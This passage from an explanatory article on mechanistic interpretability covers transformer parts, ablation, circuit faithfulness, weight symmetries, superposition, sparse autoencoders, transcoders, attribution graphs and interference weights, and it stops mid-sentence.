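# Finding functional units and essential weights in large language models

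## What a functional unit would be, and why weights alone do not show one

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Nearly all current ones are transformers, a type of neural network. What a transformer does depends on its weights (also called parameters), which are billions or even trillions of numbers set during training and fixed afterwards. Training starts with random weights, runs the model on enormous amounts of text, and adjusts the weights after each prediction to make the correct next word slightly more likely. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model and record every number it computes, but as Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* points out, this data doesn't explain the model or let anyone predict its response to a new prompt.

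Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what goes on inside trained models, and they need parts to talk about. A functional unit is a part of the model, at any scale, that does a job somebody can state and does it as a distinct part. Nobody designed such units into language models, as engineers do with most machines, so researchers have to find out whether the models have any and how large they are.

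### The parts of a transformer

The unfinished sentence "The parents near the car" should continue with "are", not "is". The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and a large table of weights called the embedding turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still study because it is small, each vector has 768 entries. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. Every later layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back in, so the stream is a running sum. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own.

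Attention layers move information between token positions. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel, and each head has four weight matrices. The query and key matrices together determine how much a position draws on each earlier position. The value and output matrices determine what information the head carries over. In the example, some head presumably has to carry the information that "parents" is plural past the singular "car" to the end of the phrase.

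The MLP (multilayer perceptron) that follows each attention layer handles every position separately. It computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{out}\,\phi(W_{in}\,x),$$

where $x$ is the stream vector and $\phi$ is a nonlinearity, a simple function applied to each number on its own. ReLU, for instance, replaces negative numbers with zero. A neuron is one of the hidden numbers after $\phi$. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has entries, and MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's weights. After the last layer the unembedding matrix converts the stream vector into one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The higher the logit, the more probable the token.

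Activations are all the numbers the model computes while processing an input. Unlike weights, they depend on that input. A neuron with input weights (2, −1) has activation 2 when the stream contains (1, 0). The same neuron has activation 0 when the stream contains (0, 1), because the weighted sum is −1 and ReLU replaces negative values with 0. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares the weights to a compiled program and the activations to the contents of the computer's memory while the program runs.

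### Candidate units

GPT-2 small has about 124 million weights, 36,864 neurons, 144 attention heads and 12 layers. Any of these could be the scale at which one can describe what each part does, and researchers have also proposed units that do not appear on the architecture diagram.

| Candidate | What it is | A job it might have |
|---|---|---|
| Single weight | One fixed number linking two activations | Raise the score of "are" when a certain neuron is active |
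| Neuron | One hidden unit of an MLP | Respond to plural subjects |
| Attention head | One parallel part of an attention layer | Copy a name from earlier in the text |
| Layer | All the heads, or the whole MLP, at one depth | Look up facts about a word |
| Feature | A property that the model represents, usually as a direction in activation space | Stand for "the subject is plural", perhaps across many neurons |
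| Circuit | A small set of connected units that accounts for one behaviour | Make verbs agree with subjects |
| Larger module | A group of circuits serving a broad ability | Grammar, or arithmetic |

These candidates are compatible, since a circuit is made of smaller units. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known circuit, a set of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small. The circuit completes a sentence that first names Mary and John and then has John hand a drink to somebody, so the right next word is "Mary". Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a group called name movers copies the other name to the output.

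### Essential parts and understood parts

A part of a language model is essential if removing it damages the model's behaviour by some stated measure. Its function is known if somebody can say what it computes. A part can meet either condition without meeting the other. For example, someone who knows nothing about cars can pull out a cable under the bonnet and find that the car no longer starts, without learning whether the cable carries fuel, current or a signal. The same person can see what the rear wiper does, although the car drives without it.

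Researchers test for the former by ablation, which means removing a part or replacing its activation to see what changes. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, which is often not a neutral change. If a head's output stays near 11 on every input, later layers may depend on that constant, and setting it to 0 would then disrupt computations unrelated to the head's job. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a reference set of texts, which keeps what is constant across those texts and removes what varies. The choice of reference set therefore determines what information is removed. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, which kept the information about grammar but removed the information about which name was repeated.

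Ablation can show that a part matters without showing what it does. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits made of attention heads and whole MLPs for six tasks in five models. For most tasks the circuit was essential, in that removing it reduced accuracy more than removing a random set of parts of the same size and type. But removing a different task's circuit did about as much damage, because the circuits consisted largely of the same MLPs. The difference was 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. Circuits built from individual neurons were much more specific to their task, but only about 4% of the neurons that mattered for a given example were among those that recurred in at least half of the examples.

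Ablation can also miss parts that matter. Wang and colleagues found backup heads that start copying the name only after the regular name movers are removed, so the damage from the removal understates what the name movers had been doing. They also found that GPT-2 small still did the task well after losing any single MLP other than the first, but failed completely after losing all the later ones together. Showing that the model can do without one part therefore doesn't show that it can lose that part along with others.

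### Scoring a circuit

For a whole circuit there are two standard scores. Let $m$ be a measure of performance, such as the average logit of the correct verb minus that of the wrong one. Write $m(M)$ for the full model, $m(\varnothing)$ for the model with every unit ablated, $m(C)$ for the model with everything outside circuit $C$ ablated, and $m(M \setminus C)$ for the model with only the circuit ablated. In the form that Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use, following Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*,

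$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(M\setminus C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0, so lower completeness is better, despite the name. Suppose a model scores 4.0 on verb agreement, 0.5 with everything ablated, 3.3 with only the circuit intact, and 1.9 with only the circuit ablated. The circuit's faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5)/(4.0 − 0.5) = 0.8, and its completeness is (1.9 − 0.5)/(4.0 − 0.5) = 0.4. The circuit can do 80% of the task alone, but the rest of the model can still do 40% without it, so the circuit leaves out something that duplicates part of its work.

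Faithfulness can exceed 1. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) attributes this to heads that push against the correct answer, so a circuit that omits them outperforms the model it is supposed to explain. The scores also depend on the ablation method. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six choices an experimenter must make, including which value to substitute and at which token positions. They found that seven well-known studies had each used a different combination of these choices, and that small changes in them shifted the scores of published circuits considerably. Neither score measures understanding, since the entire model, taken as its own circuit, scores a perfect 1 and 0.

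### Many weight settings compute the same function

All of these tests work by running the model. Reading the jobs off the weights would be simpler, but the weights alone do not show them, because many different sets of weights can compute the same function.

Suppose matrix $W_A$ writes two numbers into a channel and matrix $W_B$ reads them out, with nothing in between. The output depends only on the product $W_B W_A$. For any invertible matrix $R$,

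$$W_B W_A = (W_B R^{-1})(R\,W_A),$$

because $R^{-1}R$ cancels. Now let $R$ be a rotation by 45 degrees:

$$W_A=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad W_B=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad R=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

In the original version $W_A$ has two nonzero weights, and one can imagine that the channel's first number carries "plural" and its second "past tense". After the rotation the matrices are

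$$R\,W_A\approx\begin{pmatrix}1.41&-0.71\\1.41&0.71\end{pmatrix},\quad W_B R^{-1}\approx\begin{pmatrix}2.12&2.12\\-0.71&0.71\end{pmatrix}.$$

Two separate weights have become four mixed ones, and each number in the channel now seems to represent both plurals and tense. Multiplying either pair of matrices gives the same product, with 6 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

The residual stream is a channel of this kind. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) took a trained model of 200 million weights, with a normalisation step modified so as not to depend on the coordinates, and multiplied a random rotation into every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream. The model's loss, its average prediction error, barely changed, and by much less than it does when the model is retrained from a different random start. Inside an attention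 head, the map need not be a rotation. According to Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, any invertible map can be inserted between query and key, or between value and output, without changing the head's output, as long as its inverse is applied too. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) notes that some ways of encoding word position restrict which maps work. Theus and colleagues also aligned separately trained GPT-2 models by undoing such differences, and could then move in a straight line from one set of weights to the other with little or no rise in loss. Two models can therefore be closely related even if their weights look unrelated when compared one by one.

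This affects methods that rank a model's parts by numbers computed from its weights. A common ranking uses gradients, which measure how fast the loss changes as a weight changes. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, multiplied heads' query weights by a constant and divided their key weights by the same constant, which changed the gradient ranking without changing the model's predictions. In the most extreme of 14 pruning tests, the rankings before and after rescaling differed on four of the 22 heads to delete, and the two pruned models scored 50.92% and 94.84% on a sentiment task where guessing gets about half right. Rescaling did not change rankings based on ablating heads.

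MLP neurons are different because a nonlinearity sits between the two matrices. ReLU leaves the hidden values (0, 1) unchanged. If we first rotate them by 45 degrees, they become (−0.71, 0.71), and ReLU turns them into (0, 0.71). Rotating back then gives (0.5, 0.5) instead of (0, 1), so the rotation no longer cancels. With GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, Theus and colleagues allow only a reordering of the neurons, and with ReLU slightly more. Kim points out that in the gated MLPs of many recent models, one can also rescale a neuron's activation and compensate in its output weights, which changes the units of measurement but does not mix neurons.

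Elhage and colleagues (2021) call such a set of coordinates a privileged basis, meaning that something in the architecture encourages features to line up with individual coordinates. This alignment is not guaranteed, and many neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The stream's coordinates are also not quite as interchangeable as the algebra suggests. In the group's 2023 experiments, a typical layer had extreme values in 20 to 60 of its 1,280 coordinates. They suspect that the cause is Adam, the standard training algorithm, which adjusts its step size for each weight separately, but they did not prove it.

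### A weight's size does not show when it is used

Reading products of matrices avoids the rotation problem, because the rotation leaves these products unchanged. For example, multiplying a neuron's output weights by a later neuron's input weights gives a virtual weight, which is the first neuron's direct linear effect on the later one through the residual stream.

A weight affects the output only through the activation it multiplies. A weight of 5 that reads a neuron active on one token in a million contributes nothing on all the others, while a weight of 0.1 that reads a neuron with a steady activation of 20 contributes 2 every time. Sorting by size ranks the first weight higher, even though the second contributes more on almost every token. Olah illustrates this with the line of code y = x + 5, which means nothing to a reader who does not know what x and y are. The weights determine how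 the model responds to any given text, but not which texts it will receive or how often.

In transformers without MLPs, one can interpret the weights by multiplying the matrices all the way from input tokens to output tokens, because people know what tokens mean. The MLP's nonlinearity prevents this, so someone has to find out what the intermediate activations represent. Even then, large weights can mislead. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* cites an earlier finding that many virtual weights between features in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens, because the two features were never active together.

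### Five views of where the units are

Researchers disagree about what to do next. Many think that a model's functions overlap inside its neurons (superposition), so one has to learn the features from activations, as Marks and colleagues did. Others split the weight matrices into simple pieces and look for one mechanism in each, an approach called parameter decomposition. Arora and colleagues argue that ordinary MLP neurons already work as units for tracing circuits. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) represents the view that one should train models to have readable parts from the start. Still others think that a complete account of a model's parts is the wrong goal, and aim for partial explanations that are good enough for a particular use.

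## The view that functions overlap, so features must be learned from activations

The most common explanation for polysemantic neurons is that a language model has to represent more features than it has dimensions. These features include famous people, legal terms, rhymes, programming errors and many other things, but the residual stream of GPT-2 small could represent only 768 of them if each needed its own dimension. According to the superposition hypothesis, models fit in more features by giving them overlapping directions. A space with many dimensions contains a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other, so the overlaps can be small, although each active feature still looks a little like several others. On this view, a neuron responds to unrelated things because it contributes to the directions of several unrelated features.

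Superposition is only one possible explanation for polysemanticity. A layer with two neurons might represent two features, $x$ and $y$, with one neuron tracking $x+y$ and the other $x-y$. Both neurons would look polysemantic even though the layer has enough dimensions for both features, and a change of coordinates would give each feature its own axis. Under superposition, no change of coordinates can do this, because there are more features than axes. People who think features are in superposition therefore try to learn them from large numbers of recorded activations.

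### A network with more features than dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks really do store features this way. The input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, each standing for one feature. A feature is 0 with probability $S$ (its sparsity), and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into $m$ hidden numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then tries to recover it:

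$$h = Wx,\qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b),\qquad L=\sum_x\sum_i I_i\,(x_i-x'_i)^2.$$

Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction that represents feature $i$ in the hidden layer, and $I_i$ is the feature's importance. With 20 features and 5 hidden dimensions, a network trained on features that were always active represented only the five most important ones. As the features became sparser, the network represented more of them, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions. A network without the ReLU never represented more than five.

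The smallest interesting case has five equally important features in two dimensions. When each feature is active 5% of the time, their directions form a regular pentagon. Neighbours are 72 degrees apart and overlap by cos 72° ≈ 0.31, while the other pairs are 144 degrees apart and overlap by cos 144° ≈ −0.81. With directions of length 1 and no bias $b$, the network recovers the following values:

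| Input | | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only feature 1 active | True value | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Before ReLU | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| | After ReLU | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Features 1 and 3 active | True value | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| | Before ReLU | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| | After ReLU | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |

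When only feature 1 is active, the squared errors add up to 1.5 before the ReLU and 0.19 after it, because the ReLU removes the large negative overlaps. The network could instead give two features a dimension each and ignore the other three. The error would then be 0 when one of the two is active and 1 when one of the others is, or 0.6 on average. So the pentagon has a lower error than dropping three features only if there is a ReLU. A slightly negative bias can reduce the remaining overlaps of 0.31, and the trained networks made their directions a little longer to compensate for the bias.

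The pentagon fails badly when features 1 and 3 are active together. The network's output then shows almost nothing for either of them and instead shows feature 2, which is absent. But if each feature is active 5% of the time, two or more are active together on only about 2% of inputs. If each were active half the time, that would happen on 81% of inputs, and the arrangement would be useless.

Elhage and colleagues also tried a version with a ReLU on the hidden layer, which turns the hidden numbers into neurons. Some neurons represented a single feature, while others were polysemantic, meaning they represented several. Polysemantic neurons became more common as the features became sparser. Elhage and colleagues suggested that a real model may be a noisy simulation of a much larger, sparser network with one neuron per feature, but said it was very unclear how far their results would carry over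 to real networks.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

In the toy model, the researchers chose the features themselves. Nobody has a list of a language model's features, so researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to find candidates. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) did this for a one-layer transformer in *Towards Monosemanticity*. According to Anthropic's summary, they split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

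The procedure starts by running the language model on a large body of text and recording the activation vector $x$ at one place, such as the residual stream after a certain layer. In the standard version, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, take as their baseline, an encoder turns $x$ into a much longer list $z$, and a decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

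$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x-b_{pre})+b_{enc}),\qquad \hat x=W_{dec}\,z+b_{pre}.$$

Training adjusts these matrices and biases, but not the language model, to reduce

$$L=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the sum of the entries of $z$, so a larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Each entry of $z$ measures how active one feature is, and the matching column of $W_{dec}$ is that feature's direction. Together, the columns form the dictionary. A person or another language model then reads the passages on which a feature is most active and describes what they have in common. Researchers usually call the dictionary's entries features, although the autoencoder's training does not guarantee that the language model uses them.

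The penalty also shrinks the activations of features that should be strongly active. Gao and colleagues dropped it and instead kept the $k$ largest entries of $z$, setting the others to zero. Another problem was that as much as 90% of a dictionary's entries could stop activating altogether if nothing was done. Gao and colleagues reduced this to 7% in their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million features for GPT-4.

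### From autoencoders to transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point but not how an MLP turns one set of activations into the next. Its features tend to be mixtures of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the effect of an earlier feature on a later one changes from input to input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, therefore trained a network to imitate the MLP. A transcoder has the same encoder-decoder form, but it reads the MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output:

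$$L=\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x)-\mathrm{TC}(x)\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1 .$$

The language model again stays frozen while the transcoder trains, on up to billions of tokens according to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026).

Because the transcoder replaces the whole MLP, the direct contribution of feature $i$ to a feature $j$ in a later layer is $z_i\,(d_i\cdot e_j)$, where $d_i$ is feature $i$'s decoder column and $e_j$ is feature $j$'s encoder row. The product $d_i\cdot e_j$ is a virtual weight that is the same for every input, so only the activation $z_i$ depends on the text. Dunefsky and colleagues used the same method to find which tokens activate a feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, without looking at any text. The top tokens were oglu, owsky, zyk, chenko and kowski, so the feature seems to respond to Polish and similar surnames. In a blind comparison on another model,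 they found a recognisable pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 autoencoder features, which is too small a difference to favour either method.

### Tracing one prompt

Anthropic's interpretability team extended this to whole models in 2025. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced the cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

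$$\hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'},$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the activations of the features that read at layer $\ell'$. All layers train together, on the summed reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty. A single feature can then do what would otherwise take a chain of similar features in successive layers, which makes the circuits much simpler.

Replacing the MLPs with these features gives a replacement model. For a small 18-layer transformer, the best replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, which excluded prompts where the original was wrong or very confident. That is not close enough to explain individual answers, so for each prompt the team adds error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct, and copies the attention patterns from the original model. The corrected version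 gives exactly the original output on that prompt. With attention and normalisation held fixed, the direct effects between features are linear, so each effect is an activation multiplied by a weight.

An attribution graph maps these effects. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error nodes and the possible outputs, and its edges are the direct effects between them. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning keeps only the nodes that most influence the output, which typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the behaviour explained by about 20%. Researchers then group related features by hand.

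*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, using a transcoder with 30 million features. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model correctly answered "Austin". It could have memorised the answer or worked it out by first identifying the state as Texas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated a group that promotes the names of capitals. The Texas features and this group both led to features that promote "Austin". The graph also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model apparently used both the two-step route and a shortcut.

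The graph describes the replacement model, so the team tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features promoting capitals hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This swap is better evidence than an ablation alone, because the team predicted which wrong answer would replace the right one.

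Lindsey and colleagues said that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. They also said that the cases they published were successes, and that even these captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that other groups have since rebuilt the method for open models, including Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

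A common objection is that the learned features miss too much. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the reconstruction from their 16-million-feature autoencoder, the model's loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. The same autoencoder scores 98.2% on an older measure, which compares this rise in loss with the rise from setting the activations to zero. The compute figure is more informative, because zeroing the residual stream is so destructive that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison.

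Gao and colleagues found that larger dictionaries reduce the error, but the curves they fitted levelled off above zero. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a large and sparse enough dictionary would end up with one entry per data point, which explains nothing. Error nodes at least show how much is missing. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, a user hid a request for malware behind scrambled spelling and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

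### Dictionaries of different sizes give different features

Larger dictionaries also change what the features represent. Bricken and colleagues found an example of feature splitting, in which a feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, became three features in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text. Ameisen and colleagues encountered feature splitting when they wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". They expected to find a feature that promotes this word, but no feature was active on all twelve. A general feature can also stop activating on cases that a more specific feature covers, so that it represents something like "US cities except New York and Los Angeles".

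Splitting would be harmless if the dictionaries were converging on a final list of features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They tested completeness by moving features from one GPT-2 dictionary into another half its size. Features without a close match in the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstruction, so it was missing information. The larger dictionary had 657 such features out of 1,536, including one for the phrase "make sure".

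To test whether features are atomic, they trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a dictionary with 49,152 entries. A feature for Albert Einstein split into features for scientists, famous people, Germany, words starting with a capital E and a few other things. The sparsity penalty helps explain this. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries, one for each colour and each shape, needs two of them to describe a blue square, while a dictionary with nine entries, one for each combination, needs only one. The penalty favours the nine-entry dictionary, even if the model represents colour and shape separately. The decomposition accounted for only 55% of the variance in the feature directions, but that is enough to show that many entries are not basic units.

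Transcoders also don't learn a unique set of features. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) trained pairs of transcoders from different random starts. With about 32,000 features, 9,800 had a close match in the other transcoder. With a million features, only 22,000 did. They also argue that many transcoder features are effectively ordinary neurons.

The usual reply is pragmatic. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing whichever suits the task. Ameisen and colleagues group split features by hand, and suggest that dictionaries with several levels of detail, such as Matryoshka autoencoders, might make this unnecessary. In *Circuits Updates* (2026), Anthropic's team still described sparse autoencoders as a valuable tool. This defence of the method is reasonable, but it means no longer expecting a big enough dictionary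 to list the model's true parts.

### Attention and the weights

Attribution graphs also treat attention patterns as given. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show why the model attended to that word. The reason is presumably that the word followed "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues say their graphs are essentially useless for many prompts of this kind. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method that explains attention patterns by interactions between features and adds those interactions to the graphs.

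A more basic limit is that all of these methods start from activations on particular inputs. Sharkey and colleagues point out that dictionary learning decomposes what goes into and comes out of a model's mechanisms, but not the mechanisms themselves, which are in the weights. Transcoders partly address this, since their virtual weights hold for every input. But those weights belong to the transcoder, which could reproduce an MLP's output in a different way from the MLP itself. Ameisen and colleagues found that their replacement model predicted the effects of changing a feature reasonably well a few layers later, but much worse many layers later. They also found most of the virtual weights hard to interpret, partly because real connections are mixed with interference weights, which do nothing useful.

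## What appears when the weights between features are read directly

An attribution graph explains one answer to one prompt, whereas virtual weights hold for every prompt and could in principle describe the whole model. The obstacle is interference weights, which do nothing useful or even make the model's predictions worse. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, say that avoiding them was the main reason Anthropic's team turned to attribution graphs.

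### Where interference weights come from

The overlaps in the pentagon network from the previous section are interference weights. The network's task is to copy each feature to itself, so the ideal weight between two different features is 0, and the actual weights of 0.31 and −0.81 serve no purpose.

A better arrangement of the directions can shrink the overlaps only so far. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, gives the limit for $d$ directions of length 1 in $m$ dimensions, where $d$ is larger than $m$:

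$$\sum_{i\neq j}(w_i\cdot w_j)^2\;\ge\;\frac{d(d-m)}{m}.$$

For 100 features in 20 dimensions, the squared overlaps between different features sum to at least 400. There are 9,900 ordered pairs of different features, so the squared overlap averages at least 0.04. This corresponds to interference weights of about 0.2, compared with a real weight of 1 from each feature to itself.

Olah and colleagues trained a network of this size twice from different random starts. The real weights were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights in one network bore no relation to those in the other. If language models were like this, ignoring small weights would solve most of the problem. But the base64 feature that Bricken and colleagues found had real and interference weights of similar sizes, so Olah and colleagues built a harder example. The network has to imitate

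$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(Ax+v),$$

where $A$ connects 128 input features to 128 output features. Only about 205 of its 16,384 entries are nonzero. The network must do this through 16 dimensions, using one matrix $W_{down}$ to compress the input and another, $W_{up}$, to expand it again. Its virtual weights are the entries of $W_{up}W_{down}$, and here the real and interference weights overlapped strongly in size.

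There are two ways to define interference in such a network. The first is as the difference between the actual weights and the ideal ones in $A$, but nobody knows the ideal weights of a language model. The second is to remove one virtual weight at a time and count that weight as interference if the loss falls or stays the same. This works in any model but takes a great deal of compute.

The ideal weights can't always be recovered mathematically by treating the actual weights as a compressed version of them. That method assumes each actual weight is a sum of contributions from ideal weights, and Olah and colleagues give a simple counterexample. In their example, a network has to double two features, which it stores as opposite directions in a single dimension. One weight of 2 doubles both features, although the two ideal weights add up to 4.

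### Connections that are never used

The earlier finding about unused virtual weights comes from Ameisen and colleagues, who checked all the connections of 1,000 features against about 150 million tokens of text. Many of the smallest weights went unused, as did a significant proportion of the largest positive weights, those beyond the 99.9999th percentile. The researchers call this result suggestive rather than conclusive, because their sample may have missed the texts where a connection matters. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* attributes the result to Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the appendix by Ameisen and colleagues presents it as evidence about the 18-layer research model.

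They also tried correcting the weights with statistics about which features are active together. If $V_{ij}$ is the virtual weight from feature $i$ to feature $j$, and $a_i$ and $a_j$ are their activations, the two corrected versions are

$$V^{\mathrm{ERA}}_{ij}=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_j>0)\,a_i\big]\,V_{ij},\qquad V^{\mathrm{TWERA}}_{ij}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}.$$

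ERA (expected residual attribution) is a connection's average effect over tokens where the target feature is active. TWERA, the target-weighted version, gives more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the largest virtual weights were to features with no clear relation to games. When Ameisen and colleagues sorted the connections by TWERA instead, many more of the top ones made sense.

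Besides removing interference, the correction also gives some extremely small virtual weights a large TWERA, which means that much of the ranking comes from coactivation statistics rather than from the weights. *Circuit Insights* (2025) objects that this makes the method depend on the chosen dataset. TWERA also misses inhibition. If one feature always prevents another from activating, the two are never active together, so their connection gets a score of zero even though the inhibition works perfectly.

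TWERA can still help establish what a feature does. Anthropic's team found two features that both respond to the word "green" and promote similar words. When the team suppressed the first and asked for the colour of grass, the model answered "Red", but suppressing the second did not change the answer. According to TWERA, the second feature leads mostly to features for hexadecimal colour codes. Suppressing it did change the model's answer when the team asked for the hex value of green, from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. In a small test with ten groups of similar features, a language model had to rank which feature in each group would change the answer to a prompt. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5, it scored 0.446 with the usual descriptions and 0.355 when it also saw the TWERA connections.

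Studying only a narrow domain is another way to avoid interference. Ameisen and colleagues kept only features that were active on two-digit addition problems, which left 2,931 of them in the 18-layer model. Most of the virtual weights between these features were interpretable. For example, features for the two numbers being added lead to features for combinations of digits, which lead to features for the sum.

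### A transformer written out as 331 million weights

Turner, Wu and Batson of Anthropic put the idea to its most direct test in August 2026, by writing out every virtual weight of a language model and measuring what the weights do. Their model is a transformer with one layer and 2.9 million weights, trained on about 98 million tokens of English text and code. It has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, four attention heads and a residual stream with 256 entries. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder that has 4,096 features, and then multiplied out the matrices along every path. This gives six families of virtual weights, whose sizes follow from the number of tokens, positions, features and heads:

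| Source | Target | Path | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token or position | Output token | Direct | 21.0 million |
| Token or position | Output token | Through an attention head | 83.9 million |
| Token or position | Feature | Direct | 21.0 million |
| Token or position | Feature | Through an attention head | 83.9 million |
| Token or position | Token or position | Attention score between the two | 104.9 million |
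| Feature | Output token | Direct | 16.8 million |

The total is about 331 million, more than 100 times the number of original weights. With an extra term for the transcoder's errors, the expanded model computes exactly the same outputs as the original.

Training could not set all these virtual weights separately. For instance, the direct weights from input tokens to output tokens are the product of the embedding and unembedding matrices. Each matrix has about a million weights, but their product has nearly 17 million entries. Changing one token's vector to improve one entry also changes thousands of others.

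The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after the token "IN". Three paths contribute to this prediction. The direct path from the input gives its highest score to " Mrs", the attention path to "ely", and the MLP path to "ATION". The model still predicts "E" because it is the only continuation that gets a fairly high score from all three.

"IN" also has direct virtual weights to the output tokens, and the largest of these raises the score of "utions". This token never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight can only make predictions worse. It seems to be large only because the model has to fit so many connections into 256 dimensions. Turner and colleagues say that, as far as they know, nobody had previously identified a specific interference weight in a trained transformer by its effect on the loss.

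### Effectiveness and helpfulness

A large virtual weight may do nothing, and one that does something may do harm. Turner and colleagues therefore measured two properties of each weight. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the model's output probabilities, for better or worse. They estimate it as

$$\mathrm{effectiveness}(w)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big],$$

where $a$ lists what the weight adds to each logit and $p$ is the model's probability for each token. The formula uses the variance because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. It approximates the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the outputs with and without the weight. The result is in nats, the unit of loss when one uses natural logarithms. Halving the probability of the correct token adds 0.69 nats.

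For a weight that leads straight to output token $j$, the formula becomes

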